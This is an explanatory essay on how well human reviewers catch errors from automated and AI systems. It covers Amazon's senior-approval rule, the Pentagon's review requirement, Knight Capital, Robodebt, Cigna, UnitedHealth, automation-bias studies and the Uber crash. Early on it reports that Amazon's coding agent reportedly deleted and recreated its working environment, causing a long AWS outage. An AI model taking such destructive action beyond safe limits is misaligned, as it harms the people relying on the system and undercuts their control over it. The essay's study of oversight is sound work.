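In March 2026 Amazon responded to a run of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. A software error had taken down its shopping website and app for nearly six hours that month. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" involving changes made with AI. Amazon already had ordinary code review, but a separate approval for AI-generated work was new, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes.

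It is unclear how much of the trouble AI caused. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* says only some of the incidents involved AI tools, and Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* says Amazon has not confirmed all the causes. In December 2025, there was a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Several news reports said an AI tool had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon called its two outages that month "extremely limited", saying that one affected a single service in parts of mainland China and the other did not affect anything AWS customers would see. It has tended to blame such incidents on the access people gave the tools.

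If the reports about the deletion are right, Amazon's explanation is somewhat persuasive. An agent with permission to delete a running system can do so before anyone submits a pull request, so a senior engineer's approval of the code would come too late. Limiting the agent's access, or refusing its request at the prompt, could have prevented the damage.

For faulty code, the rule at least gives the decision to someone with the competence and authority to refuse, but that person may not have the time. A senior engineer would need five hours a day to review 20 changes at 15 minutes each. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, according to the Financial Times, and engineers complained of a growing workload. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

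The rule also depends on telling AI-assisted changes apart from others. As more code involves AI, the rule comes to require senior approval for nearly everything that less experienced engineers write. According to Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Amazon revised its guideline for the role of software engineers in October 2026 to stress results over the choice of tools. That emphasis fits poorly with a rule that applies only when engineers use one kind of tool, but it does not mean that Amazon has dropped the rule.

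### The Pentagon's rule for critical software

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires its components to have a person review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. The requirement is in its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), which took effect on 8 September. For example, a change to software that prevents accidental missile launches would need human approval, while a new colour scheme for a training website might not.

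The Pentagon instruction treats all AI-generated code as unverified input. Before the code joins a codebase, a person or tool must review it for security vulnerabilities, logical errors and subtle bugs, with the same or similar rigour as for code written by hand. Developers remain fully accountable for what they produce with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this as a hint that they could bear the consequences if things go badly. The instruction exempts software built with research and prototype funding until it goes into acquisition or operational use, and components can request exceptions.

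Some military programmers already appear to review AI-generated code strictly. The software modernisation lead at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division said in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* that teams there reject about 70% of such code before it reaches production. This is one official's estimate and may partly reflect the AI model's quality, but teams that reject most of the code they get are not approving it by reflex.

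Whether other teams review as seriously will depend on how they apply the instruction. It requires training on the risks of AI-generated code, but its section on AI sets no minimum review time and no limit on how much code one person may approve. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer who used the AI, or anyone to measure how many faults reviewers catch.

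## Where do companies and public offices decide with little human review?

In finance, welfare and insurance, some decisions have had no human reviewer, and qualified people have signed others without opening the file. Organisations rarely publish how long their staff spend on a decision, so most of what outsiders know comes from regulators, public inquiries, leaked documents and lawsuits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

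For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, traded shares that no customer had asked for. Knight lost more than $460 million. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

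The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once it had bought all the shares a customer had ordered. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. Two years later the firm moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, so if anything switched it on, it would keep sending orders without end.

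In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. When the programme opened on 1 August, the eighth server responded to the setting by running Power Peg. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the server had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

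Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, but the people on the loop had warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't show it, raise an alert or stop any orders. Several kinds of trade went into the same account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

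Knight's staff had the authority and good reason to disconnect SMARS, but they lacked a clear picture of the problem and a rule for when to shut the system down. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

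The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found a defect in Knight's annual certification. Brokers' chief executives must certify every year that their firm's risk controls comply with SEC rules, but in March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference. Correct wording would not have stopped any trades, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the agency's first case under the rule.

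### Robodebt and the missing officer

Knight's software ran out of control, but the software behind Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, worked as the government had designed it to.

Australians on income-tested benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared those reports with income figures from the tax office. Before Robodebt, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment each year, and looked for more information before deciding whether the person owed anything.

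Robodebt removed that check. It began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. The department now told recipients about the mismatch and left them to explain it. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce the payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result.

An example with invented figures and a simplified benefit rule shows the problem. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. In the second half she has no work and correctly receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

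| | What happened in the second half | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 (A$26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it gives wrong answers for people with irregular work, who are common among those moving on and off benefits. An officer who saw one payslip from the student's job, or asked when the job ended, would have found the mistake.

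The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It described the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

In effect, the recipients became the reviewers. They had a strong motive to find errors but often lacked the evidence. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so somebody who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed six-year-old payslips. If they ignored the letter, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refund.

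Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Compliance officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 20 years to review 400,000 cases. The old system therefore left many mismatches unexamined, and some of those were probably real overpayments. But the officers' slow pace also limited how many people a bad method could affect.

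In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. A A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The government later accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments. One proposal was to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An outside expert could have quickly found the flaw in the averaging rule by testing it on one irregular work history.

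### Signing without reading

Requiring a human signature again does not necessarily mean that the signer will check the decision, as the American mortgage crisis showed. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home, and it supports its case with a sworn statement from an employee who knows the loan's records. In 2010 it emerged that employees at several large mortgage companies were signing these statements in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as "robo-signing".

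One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month. Working 20 eight-hour days a month, with no breaks or other duties, the employee would have had 58 seconds for each. That might be enough time to compare one balance with a computer record, but not to examine a borrower's payment history. The employee admitted to relying on other people for the facts.

The court had asked for someone's personal knowledge to protect against errors in the records, and a signature from someone who hadn't looked gave no such protection. An unread statement could still be accurate, since many of the borrowers had fallen behind. Several lenders paused repossessions that autumn. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering robo-signing and other abuses.

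### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require health insurers to have a doctor on their staff review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

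Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it will cover each one for. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill against this list. Cigna pays automatically if they match, and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

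At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the PxDx system, said that reviewing each claim by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and that for cheap tests the review could cost more than the test. He also said that PxDx only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

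Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed the letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid.

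Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody at Cigna would look again at the other 285,000. No published figure shows how many of the denials were wrong, or how often a medical director refused to sign one.

Cigna called the news coverage riddled with errors. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. According to the company, nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment, and a doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the bill. Doctors in Cigna's network should not pass the cost on to the patient. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and do review those where the codes don't match.

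Some of this correction is fair. If 94% was also the rate in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims, most of which Cigna paid faster than a person could have. Many denials may have been for simple coding mistakes. But the reply doesn't address the 1.2 seconds, and an internal presentation from 2014 undercuts the claim that the system exists to speed up payment. Cigna was then considering adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for every one of these tests without review, so PxDx could hardly make payment faster. Cigna added the test after predicting in the presentation that doing so would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial.

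Cigna says PxDx is "simple sorting technology" that uses no algorithms or AI, and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna may well be right that PxDx contains no AI, but a doctor who doesn't open the file is no better able to catch a lookup table's mistakes than a neural network's.

### What the court decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because even the patients said that doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The court disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to make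 the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

That is an important interpretation of the plans, but not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. At this stage of a case, the court assumes that most of the patients' allegations are true, including the 1.2 seconds, and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

The court did weigh evidence on whether PxDx had handled the patients' insurance claims, and it sided with Cigna on three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is on the case. A medical officer at the company swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for those three. The patients offered nothing to contradict this. The court also dismissed all six patients' legal claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. The other three patients could still pursue their case that Cigna had breached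 its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law.

On 30 October 2026, the patients suing Cigna asked the court to let them represent a class of three million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest US health insurer, concerns much more expensive decisions, and the evidence about the reviewers is weaker. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. The two sides disagree about whether that estimate only helps staff plan or in practice determines when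 the insurer stops paying.

The families of two patients who had died sued the insurer in November 2023, and others joined later. According to the complaint, as reported in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer decided he could go home while his physical therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles, and it rejected his appeal. Lokken stayed in the facility until he died about a year later, at a cost of roughly $150,000. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. His doctor recommended 100 days in a facility, and after an appeal the insurer covered 40. He paid about $70,000.

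The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the tool's predictions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. Even a target for averages would give staff a reason to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length.

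UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson called it a guide to the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists who work with patients and facilities, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors with eight to twelve weeks of training in the job. The director reviews that patient's clinical information individually.

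If the directors work this way, they do far more than Cigna's doctors reportedly did, because they have evidence apart from the prediction and can overrule it. Letting coordinators approve care but not deny it is also a sensible safeguard. But the company's description omits how many cases each director handles, how long a review takes and how often a director approves care that a coordinator doubted. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target could also influence the outcome by choosing which patients to refer.

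### The 90% error rate

Many news reports repeated the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to the newsletter, this figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge eventually reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which suggests that the overall rate is below 90%, but very sick patients with good cases may be the least able to appeal.

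Many of the denials that somebody checked a second time were reversed, but the high reversal rate doesn't separate the tool's mistakes from those of the doctors who signed the denials.

In October 2024, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited this finding in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) as a reason to let the patients see older documents. The timing fits the patients' account, but the insurer took on naviHealth's staff and procedures together with its software, so we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

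### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The judge let two contract claims proceed. Both are based on a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, much like the promise in Cigna's plans.

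The March 2026 order may eventually produce the missing evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the data. The magistrate judge expressly deferred the central question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

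The patients' case against UnitedHealth should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The order gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on a federal agency's review of its prices. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

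### What reviewers saw and who paid

The five cases differ in how much a person could have noticed before the decision took effect:

| Case | What the person saw | Time per decision | Who bore the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A growing total in a shared account, with no limit shown | None | Knight, and some other traders who got worse prices |
| Robodebt | Nothing, where the software averaged income without an officer's check | None | Benefit recipients, and later the government |
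| Robo-signing | A prepared statement, often without the loan records | Under a minute, by one employee's testimony | Homeowners, and later the mortgage companies |
| Cigna's PxDx | A batch of claims without patient records, according to former staff | 1.2 seconds on average, according to internal documents | Patients, or doctors who could not pass on the bill |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | The patient's clinical information, according to the company | Not published | Patients who paid for care themselves or left early |

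If former staff are right, more time per review would have helped Cigna's doctors only if they had used it to open the medical record or call the doctor who ordered the test.

The factor in the last column affects how quickly an organisation discovers an error. Knight was losing its own money and stopped the program within 45 minutes. Van Terheyden needed seven months to overturn one $350 denial, and Cigna learned nothing from it about the claims of people who paid without appealing. Robodebt's errors affected people who had to prove what they had earned years before, and the scheme ran for more than four years.

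## Why do reviewers approve wrong recommendations?

If Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the medical records, as former employees say, they had little chance of spotting a mistake. But reviewers also approve wrong recommendations when they have the evidence and are trying to do the job properly. Psychologists have identified several reasons, most of which have a stronger effect as the machine improves.

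### How many errors a review removes

If a system makes wrong recommendations at rate *e*, and reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of them, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*). For example, a system that is wrong 10% of the time makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 recommendations. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors leave 100, an error rate of 1%. Reviewers who catch 14%, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused, leave 860, an error rate of 8.6%.

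Reviewers also reject some recommendations that were correct. If they do so at rate *r*, the error rate after review becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, this gives:

| | No correct advice rejected | 2% rejected | 5% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Reviewers catch 14% of errors | 8.6% | 10.4% | 13.1% |

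Without review, the error rate would be 10%. Weak reviewers make the results slightly worse if they wrongly reject 2% of the good recommendations, and they break even at about 1.6%. But approving a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one are rarely equally harmful. A bank, for example, may accept many delayed payments to stop one fraud.

The formula uses a fixed value for *c*, but in practice *c* depends on how often the system fails, what the reviewer sees first and what else the reviewer has to do.

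### Missing what the machine misses

The psychologist Linda Skitka led the standard experiment on automation bias, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. She describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a certain point on the map, they had to press the correct button.

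Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction 88 times, stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The other students faced the same events with no aid:

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
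|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the other averages.)

When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 41% of the events, while students without it missed 3%. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission by following 65% of its wrong instructions, even though they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or map.

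The aid still improved the total score, because students gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. But if a mistake on the 12 events where the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as any other mistake, the students would have done better without it.

Students put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain these results. Still, those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because several mechanisms can produce the same error, and extra training does not address all of them. For example, someone who has got used to hearing announcements may look at the gauges less often, even without trusting the aid much.

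Reviewers also approve wrong recommendations because other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation poorly when they have to do manual tasks at the same time. The undergraduates in Skitka's study had to keep moving the joystick throughout. They were earning course credit and nobody's life was at stake, but the review found the same problems among experts.

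### Rare errors and long watches

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people stop searching an apparently empty image sooner and need stronger evidence to report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. This is a sensible way to save effort if all mistakes matter equally, but it is dangerous if the target is a bomb or a tumour.

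The effect can be much larger for extremely rare items. In a phone game about airport security, players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

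If reviewers missed a machine's errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed tools, improving the machine would make the reviewers worse:

| System's error rate | Share of errors missed | Error rate after review | Reviews needed to catch one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% | About 2 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | About 143 |

The better machine still leaves far fewer errors overall, but its reviewers do much more work for each error they catch, and they miss a larger share of its errors.

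Attention also declines with time. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this during the Second World War, when radar operators searching for submarines were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, although they were reading text rather than watching a dial.

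Reviewers' errors depend on how consistent a machine's accuracy is, as well as on its average accuracy. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in a study of army cadets, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures remind users to check the aid's recommendations.

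### Seeing the answer first

A person who sees a recommendation before forming an opinion may judge everything else in relation to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Radiologists do it too, as Dratsch and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, on a standard scale, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong:

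| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Everyone saw the suggestion with the image, so the study does not show how much better they would have done if they had recorded their own rating first.

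Recommendations can also pass on a bias that the reviewer does not share. In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they worked alone or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they had a low opinion of the AI's recommendations.

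Those participants were not professional recruiters, but professionals did no better at filtering out discrimination in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated by gender as one programmed to be fair. The fair AI led to less biased choices, but the professionals' own biases still influenced what they chose. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on when to override the AI.

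Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one case at a time. If two candidates are equally good, choosing either is defensible, so the discrimination appears only when someone counts a few hundred choices and finds that nearly all went to one group. A recruiter who reviews ten recommendations a week may never see enough cases to notice, however careful they are.

### Losing the skill to check

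To catch a machine's mistake, a reviewer usually has to be able to do some of the machine's work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn and keep their skills. It leaves them the unusual situations that the designers could not automate, so they need more skill than before but get less practice.

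Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still did some examinations without it. Experienced doctors working without AI found at least one of these growths in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

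That is a large fall, but the study wasn't randomized, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. It also happened within months, to doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have lost the habit of searching the whole screen rather than forgotten what a growth looks like. Either would lead them to miss growths, but a habit should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

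A reviewer who has never done the job unaided has no earlier skill to recover. The Polish study doesn't cover this group, and neither does most of the laboratory research, which rarely follows anyone for more than a few hours.

### Adding another checker

An organisation that worries about careless reviewers may add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of errors should get past both. But people who share a task often put in less effort, since each can assume that the other is paying attention. This is called diffusion of responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many mistakes in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

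Skitka tested whether working with a partner would reduce automation bias. Her team had 144 students fly the same simulator, 48 alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, but both were responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than students working alone. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, they would both have missed the same event only about 0.6 times on average.

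The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which gave them a reason to look away. With only 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from a second crew member. A parallel NASA study found that pairs of professional pilots made the same kinds of errors, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

Even two diligent reviewers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same information, as the people who reviewed the Minab target may have done.

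### A monitor with nothing to do

Several of these problems came together in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself. An operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

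| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classifies her as "other", a vehicle and a bicycle at various times, and predicts that she will stay out of its path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
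| 1.0 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the operator | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

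Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over if the danger was real. But the alert came at the end of that second, too late for anyone to react. The design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger without any help from the car.

An attentive operator probably would have noticed the woman. The NTSB calculated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond. This operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

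The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Looking away from the road usually has no consequence in a car that steers itself, whereas in an ordinary car the driver soon drifts out of the lane and gets a fright.

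The operator chose to watch television on her phone at work, so the crash is weaker evidence about people who are trying to pay attention. But Uber found 18 other operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the camera recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The company retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Uber had also given up two other safeguards. One was the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The built-in system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

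Around five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that a second operator would have had another chance to spot a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her duties. This need not conflict with Skitka's result, because the co-pilots in that study watched the same screen as the pilot while doing sums, whereas a colleague in the passenger seat can see that the driver is watching television. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again.

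### Who follows the AI?

Some people are more easily swayed than others. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for only seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

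Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice from anyone who might be better at it. People also switched less if they had done well in practice. Those with a perfect score changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got everything wrong.

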